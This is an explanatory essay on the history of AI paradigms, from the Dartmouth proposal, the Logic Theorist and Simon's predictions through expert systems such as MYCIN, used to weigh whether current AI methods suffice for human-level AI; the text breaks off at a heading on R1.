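# What the history of AI paradigm shifts tells us about whether current methods are enough

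## What does it mean to say that current AI methods are enough?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines that can do what people need intelligence to do, such as proving theorems, holding a conversation or diagnosing an illness. Researchers have worked on it under that name since the mid-1950s, and for most of that time some of them have aimed at human-level AI: AI that can do every intellectual task about as well as people can. They have gone about it in very different ways. In rough order, the main periods are:

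- symbolic AI, from 1956: programs that reason by manipulating explicit symbols under rules that people write
- expert systems, from the late 1960s to the late 1980s: symbolic programs that apply rules collected from human specialists in a narrow field
- statistical learning, from the late 1980s: programs that find patterns in data
- deep learning, from about 2012: many-layered artificial neural networks that learn from data
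- large language models, from about 2020: deep-learning systems that learn from very large amounts of text, and now usually also by trial and error on tasks

In several of these periods, people expected the methods of the day to reach human-level AI. A sufficiency claim is the claim that a given family of methods can do this without a fundamentally new idea. Whether that is true of today's methods depends a good deal on what "methods", "new idea" and "human-level" mean, and people who argue about it often define all three terms differently.

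### Paradigms

A family of methods that dominates a field is usually called a "paradigm". The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, who used it in 1962 to describe how sciences change. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) summarizes a paradigm as a set of theories and methods that a scientific community accepts as its guide to inquiry. It includes exemplars, which are model solutions that show researchers what a good problem looks like and how to approach it. Newton's laws of motion were an exemplar in physics. Most of the time, scientists work out the details of the existing paradigm, which Kuhn called normal science. When the theory keeps failing on important problems, the field enters a crisis, and a revolution replaces the old paradigm with a new one.

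Dhar applies this to AI. The exemplar of the expert-systems period was the IF/THEN rule. For machine learning in the 1990s, it was a set of past cases, each paired with the right answer, and for deep learning it was the many-layered network. The crises were bottlenecks. Builders of expert systems had to get every rule from a human specialist, which could take years. Learning from data removed that step, but somebody still had to describe each X-ray or doctor's note in terms the program could use. Deep learning automated much of this description.

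AI fits Kuhn's account only loosely, though. Kuhn's scientists were explaining nature, and their theories came into doubt when observations contradicted them. AI, as Dhar notes, is what the AI pioneer Herbert Simon called a science of the artificial, and it aims to make something. An AI paradigm fails when progress stalls, and progress may resume when computers get faster. Dhar's paradigms also build on one another more than they replace one another. In his summary, machine learning adds databases to human expertise as a source of knowledge, and deep learning adds raw images and sound to both.

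Writers on AI also disagree about how broad a paradigm is. Dhar counts large pre-trained models such as GPT-3 as a new paradigm, separate from deep learning. Others use the word for a single training recipe. A broader definition works better for a seventy-year history. In this sense, a paradigm is a family of methods, with its assumptions about what intelligence requires, that guides most work in AI for a period. Large language models then belong to the deep-learning paradigm. The choice of definition is partly arbitrary, but it affects the number of failed paradigms and any odds computed from that number.

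### How much is supposed to be enough?

The strongest version of the claim is that scaling alone is enough, so current methods will produce human-level AI if given more computation, more data and bigger models. A more modest version is that scaling plus ordinary improvements, the sort of engineering that laboratories do all the time, would be enough. The opposing view is that human-level AI needs a qualitatively new idea.

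In about 2019, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, compiled a list of published arguments called *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*. It uses "current methods" to mean techniques that engineers already know and that involve no "qualitatively new ideas". The phrase is from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who had written that it now seemed possible to build "prosaic AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a rough synonym for human-level AI), which would replicate human behavior without any qualitatively new idea about "how intelligence works". A prosaic AGI could still include inventions such as a new chip or a cleverer way of choosing training data, so long as it did not rest on a basic discovery about intelligence.

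*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines current methods differently, as a particular recipe. Developers train a large transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to predict text that people wrote. They tune it in several further stages, some of which use reinforcement learning (trial and error for a reward), and then freeze it. In use, the model gets extra computation to reason step by step, and it can look things up or call other software. The report describes a "relatively broad consensus" that this recipe will not reach human-level AGI. It lists several missing ingredients, including a nearly unlimited working context, the ability to go on learning after training, and robust decision-making in interactive environments.

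Genewein and colleagues class these ingredients as evolutions of the current paradigm, because a large research community is already working on them with the biggest models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely novel architectures or optimization procedures, and they think such shifts are nearly impossible to predict. The agreement they describe is therefore evidence that scaling alone is not enough, but it doesn't show that a new idea is needed, because scaling plus ordinary improvements might be enough. They cite no survey for this agreement, so the evidence for it is the impression that fourteen well-placed researchers have of their own field.

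Their line is blurry in places. They give a move to spiking neurons, artificial neurons that signal in pulses as brain cells do, as an example of a possible paradigm shift. Researchers have known about spiking neurons for decades, so under AI Impacts' wording they would seem to count as a current method. World models, or internal representations of how an environment behaves, appear on both sides of the line. A test based on how many people already work on an idea will also give a different result once a few large laboratories take it up. Skeptics will probably be able to find something new in whatever finally works, and enthusiasts will be able to trace its parts to older work, so both would have to say beforehand what they would count as new.

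AI Impacts named reinforcement learning among the current methods in 2019. By 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, often built on artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, had started to use as much computation as the initial training on text, or more. Someone who bet in 2019 on the methods then known can fairly count this development in their favor, unlike someone who bet only on training ever larger models on text.

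Even the growth figures that people quote for scaling contain a lot of ordinary improvement. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. Three annual factors go into this: computation per dollar grows by 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation a given result requires, by 3. Multiplied together they give

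1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which the report rounds down to 10. Without the better algorithms the product is 3.75. On a logarithmic scale, then, about 45% of the growth comes from improved methods, mostly many small changes that add up. A capability curve that keeps rising with effective compute is evidence for scaling plus ordinary improvements. It cannot show that scaling alone would have been enough.

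The definitions handle one case badly. The report lists AI that speeds up AI research as a separate route from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside scaling and paradigm shifts, and *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) keeps the same division. But AI could also speed up research before it reaches human level. Suppose a system built with today's methods finds the missing idea, and its successor reaches human level. The claim that current methods are enough would strictly be false, because a fundamentally new idea was needed, but this would matter little to someone who only wanted to know whether human-level AI was coming.

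### Dates, methods and confidence

A forecast about AI can have the wrong date, method, or level of confidence, and people who mock old predictions tend not to distinguish these errors. For example, an engineer in 2000 might review ten years of steady progress and predict, with 70% confidence, that by 2010 a type A battery will power a car for 1,000 kilometers on one charge.

If a car covers the distance on type A in 2016, she was right about the method but wrong about the date. She wasn't necessarily overconfident, since people who say 70% should be wrong three times in ten. If type A never succeeds and a car covers the distance in 2009 on type B, only her date was right. If she had instead claimed certainty because of one good laboratory cell, and type A had succeeded in 2009, she would have been right about both the date and the method but still far more confident than her evidence allowed.

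Of these errors, only the wrong method bears directly on whether current methods are enough. The pessimistic induction is the argument that present methods will probably fail because earlier promising ones did. It needs a record of methods that could not do the job, not a record of missed deadlines. Missed deadlines are much easier to check, because a forecast can be tested when its date arrives, whereas the claim that symbolic AI can reach human level has no date by which it can be checked. The historical record mostly shows researchers giving up on a method, which they may do because the money ran out or the computers were too slow.

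Overconfidence is even harder to judge from the outcome. In a 2010 passage quoted by AI Impacts, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a long series of optimistic predictions by the pioneers of each method, followed by disappointment. He adds that many of these predictions were "not obviously unreasonable at the time". This excuses the forecasters to some extent, but Chalmers finds it makes the record more troubling, because if reasonable predictions kept failing, something in the background beliefs behind them needs revising, though he did not think it was obvious what.

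Forecasts can also be too late. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected the proof in 2035. That was about nine years too late. Whether the forecasters were also overconfident depends on how wide a range they gave around that year.

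### Enough for what?

Whether current methods are enough also depends on the target, which is often AGI. *Position* (2023), a paper that proposes levels of AGI, traces the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. His AGI would rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed" and be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Later definitions are based on performance instead of a comparison with the brain, but the performance they require varies widely. AI Impacts uses a standard from a 2016 survey of experts, which requires that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Genewein and colleagues require the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A system that managed nine tasks in ten and failed completely at the tenth could meet Genewein and colleagues'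 definition but would fail the AI Impacts standard.

This has been actively disputed since September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the third of the month. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believes the company has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether the model qualifies. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a press report in which he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then wrote that "AGI has arrived". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man offered a definition, a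 test or a threshold.

The AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed for AGI, none of which is generally accepted in the field. The most striking result is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so that it has to work out the goal itself. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person in the human baseline. The two scores differ because of the software around the model, so part of the question is what to count as "the system". The same problem arises with OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A stronger internal model found the proof and Astra formalized and checked it, so the credit belongs to both models.

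ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, does not call Astra AGI. Several academics rejected the label outright in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, which is more a prediction than a finding. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney criticized the definitions. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and she objected that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. She concluded that Astra has not achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her premise seems right, but it is a better reason to suspend judgment than to conclude that Astra is not AGI.

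Some of the disagreement is about what "general" means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came with the first large language models. Those models were barely articulate, but a user could ask them for almost anything, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, answers that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first. That is a fair criticism of how the machines learn, but it doesn't apply if AGI is defined by performance, because a machine that read everything and could then do every intellectual task would qualify.

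Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets one of the most demanding standards for AGI. He and two colleagues used the phrase "As we near AGI" to introduce the DeepMind Institute, the company's forum for essays on the subject, which suggests they think AGI is close but not yet here. In October 2026 he put it two to three years away, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. His AGI must cover the full cognitive range of the human brain and think originally. He proposes giving a system only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and testing whether it can derive, unaided, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Most people would fail that test, so it requires much more than human-level AI in the ordinary sense.

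Whether current methods are enough depends on the target. If Agüera y Arcas is right about what "AGI" means, deep learning was enough some years ago. If the target is every intellectual task, a single lasting gap means that AI has not reached it. Genewein and colleagues name candidates for such a gap, including decision-making in interactive environments, though Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result has since weakened the case for that one. Anyone who picks the definition after seeing the results can make either the enthusiasts or the critics look right, so a fair assessment judges each forecaster by the target they named at the time.

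## Why did the founders of symbolic AI expect their methods to succeed?

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). In August 1955, four researchers proposed a two-month study at Dartmouth College for the following summer. John McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth. Marvin Minsky, at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets. Nathaniel Rochester had helped design IBM's 701 computer, and Claude Shannon, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had founded information theory. Their proposal started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it.

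The 1955 Dartmouth proposal rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It gave no date by which this would be achieved. McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon wanted to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. They expected ten men to make "a significant advance" on at least one of these in a summer, not to build a thinking machine. They suspected that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, but admitted that nobody had formulated this idea precisely or worked out examples. They also knew that trying every possible answer in turn was an inefficient way to solve a problem.

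The riskiest claim in the 1955 Dartmouth proposal was that the field lacked ideas more than computation. The proposal conceded that the computers of the time might be too slow and too small for many of the brain's higher functions, but said the major obstacle was that nobody could write programs that took full advantage of them. This claim turned out to be badly wrong, at least for chess.

The Dartmouth proposal also included a non-symbolic approach, listing "neuron nets" third among its seven topics. Symbolic AI came to dominate the field partly because it produced the first programs that looked intelligent.

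### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology wrote one of these programs, the Logic Theorist, in 1955 and 1956. It searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program stored axioms and theorems as strings of symbols. Given a new theorem, it worked backward, looking for something already proved that would yield the theorem in one permitted step. The number of possible steps grows quickly, so the program used heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out promising steps but do not guarantee a solution.

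The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, its proof of Theorem 2.85 was new and better than the existing one. People were rightly impressed, because finding a proof seemed to need creativity and the programmers had not put the proofs into the program.

Simon took the result as evidence about how people think, but a second program weakened that inference. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, an early attack on the field's predictions, Dreyfus (1965) pointed out that a program by the logician Hao Wang had proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes without heuristics. Wang's program also manipulated symbols under written rules, so it was a success for symbolic AI. But the theorems came from a part of logic in which a mechanical procedure can settle every formula.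 They were therefore easier for a computer than they looked, and a program could prove them without working much like a mathematician.

The General Problem Solver, which followed in about 1957, was an attempt to separate the method of solving problems from knowledge of any particular subject. Its main technique was means-ends analysis. The program compares its present situation with the goal, finds a difference, takes an action that reduces the difference, and repeats. Newell and Simon (1976), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, explained the idea with a simple equation. With numbers filled in, it might be

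5X + 3 = 2X + 15.

The goal is an expression of the form "X = some number", so the program removes whatever doesn't fit:

1. There is an unwanted 2X on the right. Subtracting it from both sides gives 3X + 3 = 15.
2. There is an unwanted 3 on the left. Subtracting it gives 3X = 12.
3. The X has an unwanted coefficient of 3. Dividing by it gives X = 4.

A program could also guess numbers and check each one, but Newell and Simon remarked that nobody would call that intelligent. Means-ends analysis reaches the solution without taking any wrong steps.

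Few problems are this simple. The General Problem Solver also solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. About halfway through, the only way to make progress is to bring two people back. A program that had to reduce the difference from the goal at every step would get stuck there, so the General Problem Solver combined means-ends analysis with search. It followed one line of moves as far as it could, then backed up and tried another.

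Many of the General Problem Solver's basic mechanisms came from recordings of people thinking aloud as they worked on problems. A method that seemed to describe human thinking, and also solved quite different kinds of puzzles on a computer, was a plausible candidate for a general theory of intelligence. But the evidence was limited because each puzzle had a clear goal and a short list of legal moves, which the researchers had supplied.

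### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon stated the general theory in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. Their physical symbol system hypothesis holds that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that combines symbols, which are physical patterns, into expressions, and has processes that create, copy, change and destroy those expressions. An expression can designate an object, meaning that the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. If an expression designates a process, the system can interpret the expression by carrying out the process. A general-purpose computer running Lisp, McCarthy's programming language for manipulating symbols, very nearly fits this definition.

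"Necessary" meant that any system with general intelligence, including a person, would prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" meant that any large enough physical symbol system could be organized to be generally intelligent. "General intelligence" meant the same scope of action as humans have, within some limits of speed and complexity.

The physical symbol system hypothesis holds that symbol systems have the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. The sufficiency claim is weaker than it sounds, because it leaves open how to organize the system, which is most of the problem. A general-purpose computer counts as a symbol system, so almost anyone who thinks that some computer program could be intelligent has to accept the sufficiency claim. An intelligent neural network running on a digital computer would not refute it. The necessity claim is more specific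 and more open to dispute, because it makes symbols a requirement for minds of every kind.

A second claim, the heuristic search hypothesis, was the one that guided research. It holds that symbol systems solve problems by generating symbol structures and modifying them step by step until they produce a solution. Unlike the first hypothesis, it specified what researchers should build, so it could fail in practice.

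Newell and Simon cited as evidence twenty years of working programs, the success of similar models in psychology, and the lack of a competing theory. They considered behaviorism and Gestalt psychology and found both too vague, but their comparison did not include neural networks, which had been on the Dartmouth list. The lack of a competitor is also poor evidence for a theory, especially in a field twenty years old.

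Newell and Simon were confident in their methods. If there were limits, they said, "they have not yet become apparent", and progress had been slow mainly because the work was laborious and the resources modest. Yet they acknowledged in the same lecture that few programs worked at an expert level. The best known were Arthur Samuel's checkers player and DENDRAL, a program for working out the structure of molecules. Chess programs played like competent amateurs, and programs that had to see, understand speech or steer a robot were nowhere near human performance. A skeptic could have called these shortfalls limits, while Newell and Simon saw them as unfinished work, and the results to date could not settle who was right.

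Newell did take the shortcomings seriously. After the first programs, he focused more and more on the inflexibilities that kept them from becoming a general theory of the mind, according to *Allen Newell* (2024), a National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir. He was still working on this in the last decade of his life.

### Simon's four predictions

In November 1957 Simon gave a speech, written with Newell, to operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like production schedules. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of it. Simon argued that operations research could handle only well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve with a known technique. Most of an executive's decisions are ill-structured. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words rather than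 a number. Simon thought heuristic programs had begun to solve such problems.

He warned his audience that the examples were "still very few". Besides the Logic Theorist, he mentioned a program that learned to tell an O from an A, one that designed small electric motors, a fair checkers player, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music. From these he concluded that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for that, but he gave ten years for four narrower achievements:

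- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

All four fell due in 1967, and on any ordinary reading all four missed.

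The theorem prediction came true, but the date depends on which theorems count as important. In 1996 a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory used symbolic search to prove the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. If that result counts, Simon was right about the method, and the proof came 29 years later than he predicted. However, few people outside the subject had heard of the conjecture, and a person had thought of it. A reader who insists on a famous result might count only the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude, a large language model, in November 2026, 59 years late. In that case, deep learning did what Simon had expected heuristic programs to do.

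Herbert Gelernter, who wrote a program for proving theorems in geometry, shared Simon's optimism about mathematics. He said in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Dreyfus noted that the prediction had failed by 1965.

The music prediction is nearly impossible to score because Simon never specified how many critics had to admire the music, or which ones. He reported that a competent judge already found the Illinois computer's music "aesthetically interesting", so by a generous standard he was predicting something that had almost happened. By a stricter standard, the best early candidate is David Cope's Experiments in Musical Intelligence, a program that still used largely symbolic methods to recombine patterns from a composer's existing works. At a concert in Oregon in 1997, thirty years after Simon's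 deadline, an audience took one of its pieces for genuine Bach. But that doesn't show that critics admired the music for itself.

Simon's prediction about psychology failed as he worded it. By 1976 Newell and Simon could claim that symbol-manipulation models dominated research on problem solving and long-term memory, which was a real achievement but far short of most theories in psychology. Gigerenzer and Goldstein write in a book chapter on Simon that the speech drew heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians. Simon continued to regard programs that simulate human thought as psychological theories in their own right, a view Gigerenzer and Goldstein call bold "for almost anyone but Simon".

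Simon never disowned the four predictions. In 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, wrote to ask him where the chess prediction had appeared. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the set "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again. That judgment is hard to accept for predictions with a ten-year limit, but it makes more sense if he cared mainly about what computers would eventually do.

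### Chess and the combinatorial explosion

Chess shows most clearly what went wrong with the dates. A chess program looks ahead by considering its own moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on. If each position offers B moves, and the program looks D half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player), there are

B<sup>D</sup>

lines of play to consider. In the middle of a game B is about 35. The table shows what follows for an imaginary computer that examines 1,000 lines a second, and for one that examines 200 million.

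| Half-moves ahead | Lines of play | Time at 1,000 a second | Time at 200 million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | about 1 second | almost none |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 25 minutes | under 0.01 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 21 days | 9 seconds |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 71 years | 3 hours |

This is the combinatorial explosion, and it affects any method that searches through combinations of steps. Faster machines help little. The second computer is 200,000 times faster than the first, but in the same time it searches only log(200,000) / log(35) ≈ 3.4 half-moves deeper.

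Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second. It could look much further ahead than the table suggests because it skipped most of the lines. Alpha-beta pruning, which chess programmers had used since about 1958, lets a program reject a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it, without looking at the other replies. At best this cuts the number of lines from 35<sup>D</sup> to roughly 2 × 35<sup>D/2</sup>. Looking twelve half-moves ahead then requires about 3.7 billion lines, or 18 seconds at Deep Blue's speed.

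Simon's chess prediction came true thirty years late, but he was less wrong about the method. The winning machine used search and evaluated positions with rules that people had largely written, which makes it symbolic AI by the broad definition of a paradigm.

He and Newell did not foresee this kind of search, though. In 1976 they warned against relying on brute force, even with "the biggest and fastest computers". They had noticed that grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred lines, and thought that a master's skill came largely from recognizing some 50,000 patterns. They listed the modest results of experiments with large search trees among the important findings of chess research. Deep Blue won by the approach they had come to consider unpromising, and it could only play chess. The founders had valued chess because they expected a program that mastered it to reveal how intelligence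 works in general, and Deep Blue gave that expectation very little support.

### Small worlds and machine translation

Another problem was that programs that worked in simple settings failed in more realistic ones. Around 1970 Terry Winograd at MIT wrote SHRDLU, which followed English instructions about colored blocks on a simulated table. It could work out what "it" referred to, plan a series of moves and explain why it had made them. But Winograd could describe in advance every object in that world and everything that might happen to it, which nobody could do for a kitchen. Simon's work on chess had a similar weakness. He announced a program that found brilliant combinations at the end of a game, but it considered only attacks in which every move gave check, which leaves the opponent very few replies. As Dreyfus complained, this simplification got little emphasis, and the middle game offers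 no similar one.

Machine translation had the same difficulty outside the laboratory. Early systems were essentially mechanical dictionaries that replaced words or phrases one after another, and progress was quick at first. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on the problem himself, explained that this progress misled people because the many problems researchers had solved were the easy ones, and the few that remained were very hard. His best-known example was the sentence "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that the pen must be a child's playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A translator needs an enormous number of such facts, which a dictionary and a grammar don't supply.

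By the mid-1960s, five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reviewed the results in 1966. It found machine translation slower and less accurate than human translation, and about twice as expensive. It saw no shortage of translators and no immediate prospect of useful machine translation. It recommended funding basic research in linguistics and tools to help human translators. Most American funding for machine translation then ended.

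Translation is the early failure that comes closest to being a case of the wrong method. ALPAC mostly judged costs and near-term prospects, so it did not show that rule-based translation could never work. Later events are better evidence, because rule-based systems kept improving for decades and some organizations found them useful, but fluent translation of ordinary text arrived only with systems that learned from large collections of examples.

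In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill published a review of the whole field of AI for the Science Research Council, the public body that funded it in Britain. He divided the work into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and a middle category meant to connect them, mainly by building general-purpose robots. He thought the first two were worthwhile but disappointing, and the third was a failure. The main reason he gave was the combinatorial explosion. Programs did well only when programmers had built in a lot of knowledge about the task, and general methods broke down on large problems. Britain then cut its support for AI sharply.

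Lighthill's diagnosis was largely right, and it was close to that of Newell and Simon, who called the explosion an "ever-present threat". But he saw it as a reason to stop funding general-purpose work, while they saw it as a reason to give programs more knowledge, which the builders of expert systems were already trying to do.

In his 1965 book, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. This was a clear prediction of human-level AI by 1985, and it was wrong. A much-quoted prediction attributed to Minsky is best left out of the case for overconfidence, because he later disputed the quotation and a journalist's report is the only evidence that he said it. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as saying that within three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being.

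### Were the expectations reasonable?

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) tries to judge the Dartmouth proposal by what people knew in 1955, and finds it surprisingly good. The founders were as close to experts as anyone could be in a field that didn't exist yet. Some had built working machines, so they had direct experience of what computers could and couldn't do. The founders also broke the problem into parts and pointed to earlier progress on some of them.

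Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the founders' confidence rested on an implicit outside view. The founders had often taken a complicated problem, made a simple model of it and improved the model until it was useful, and intelligence looked like another problem of that kind. Computers were already doing mathematics that only highly trained people could do, so understanding a sentence, which any child can do, seemed unlikely to be harder for them. In 1955 nobody had discovered what researchers later called Moravec's paradox, that things people find easy, such as seeing and moving, are often hard for computers, and the reverse.

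There were also reasons for doubt at the time. Philosophers had long pointed out how subtle the mind is, and formal logic might have succeeded only at the easy part of the problem. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes, so anyone who thought such machines nearly adequate had to assume that most of the brain's activity was unnecessary. Armstrong and colleagues wish the proposal had shown more humility, but they find no solid grounds for anyone in 1955 to have called the tasks infeasible.

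They still conclude that the proposal's predictions were "very wrong", since every task proved much harder than suggested. That seems a little severe, because the proposal promised an advance on at least one problem and set no date for the rest. They added in 2014 that nobody had yet accomplished the tasks. Machines now use language and solve problems once reserved for humans, so the central conjecture has held up better than they expected, although this progress did not come from symbolic AI.

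The same defense is harder to make for Simon's dates. In 1955 Newell surveyed the mechanisms a good chess program would need and found them so complicated that it was "impossible to predict whether they will work". In the next two years, one program beat a beginner on a reduced board and another played two passable amateur games. That evidence made it reasonable to expect chess programs to improve, but it gave almost no support for predicting that a program would be world champion by 1967. In October 1960, a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves.

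## What did expert systems achieve, and what was claimed for them?

Expert systems were an answer to the combinatorial explosion, because a program that contains a lot of knowledge about its subject needs to search less. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Herbert Simon's, drew this lesson at Stanford from the chemistry program DENDRAL. Its builders had asked chemists how they interpreted their data and had written the answers into the program. Senator (2026) compares the expert-systems boom with the present one in *Implications for AI Research* and gives the slogan of the period as "in the knowledge lies the power".

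### How an expert system reasons

An expert system consists mainly of a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, a general program that applies them. An ordinary payroll program contains tax rules too, but its programmers have fixed in advance what it does with them. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik note in *Expert Systems* (1986) that a knowledge-based payroll system could also answer hypothetical questions, such as how two more deductions would change an employee's taxes.

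MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s that advised doctors on treating infections, gave many of its rules a number for the strength of the evidence. Here are four invented rules in the same style, much simpler than the real ones:

1. IF the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, THEN the illness is meningitis (0.7).
2. IF the illness is meningitis and the headache has lasted a week, THEN the cause is tuberculosis (0.6).
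3. IF the illness is meningitis and the patient lives with someone who has tuberculosis, THEN the cause is tuberculosis (0.5).
4. IF the cause is tuberculosis, THEN recommend drugs against tuberculosis.

MYCIN worked backward from its goal, a procedure known as backward chaining. To find out whether rule 4 applies, it needs to know the cause. Rules 2 and 3 could establish that, but both require meningitis, so it turns to rule 1. None of the rules can establish that a patient has a fever, so it asks the doctor. If the doctor answers yes to every question, the calculation runs as follows:

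- Rule 1 gives meningitis a certainty of 0.7.
- Rule 2 gives tuberculosis 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.
- Rule 3 gives tuberculosis 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.
- The second piece of evidence closes part of the gap between 0.42 and 1, so the total is 0.42 + 0.35 × (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.62.

MYCIN disregarded anything at or below 0.2, so 0.62 is enough for rule 4 to apply. The numbers were specialists' judgments, not measured frequencies. A doctor who doubted the advice could ask the program to show the rules it had used.

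### MYCIN's advice against that of doctors

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis in which nobody had yet identified the microbe. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose the cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

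| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treating doctors | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Stanford specialists (average of five) | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

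MYCIN narrowly came first, with 52 favorable ratings out of 80, while the best of the Stanford specialists received 50. The differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant, as expected when one was a student who scored 30%, but this does not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. The evaluators also rejected nearly half of what the Stanford specialists prescribed, so the test measured agreement in a field where experts often disagree. Yu and colleagues concluded that MYCIN "compares favorably" with the specialists, which seems right for this task. However, the program did only part of a doctor's job, because people had already examined the patients and decided what to write in the summaries.

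Doctors never adopted MYCIN in routine practice, and later accounts differ on why. The review *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship to Reduce Mortality* attributes this to the time it took to enter data, the lack of personal computers, and ethical concerns. *Limiting Antimicrobial Resistance with Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning* (Amsterdam, 2023) attributes it to limits on the number of rules that could fit into clinical work. Senator argues more generally that diagnosis is a small part of doctors' work, so automating it would not have saved them much effort.

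### R1 at Digital Equipment Corporation

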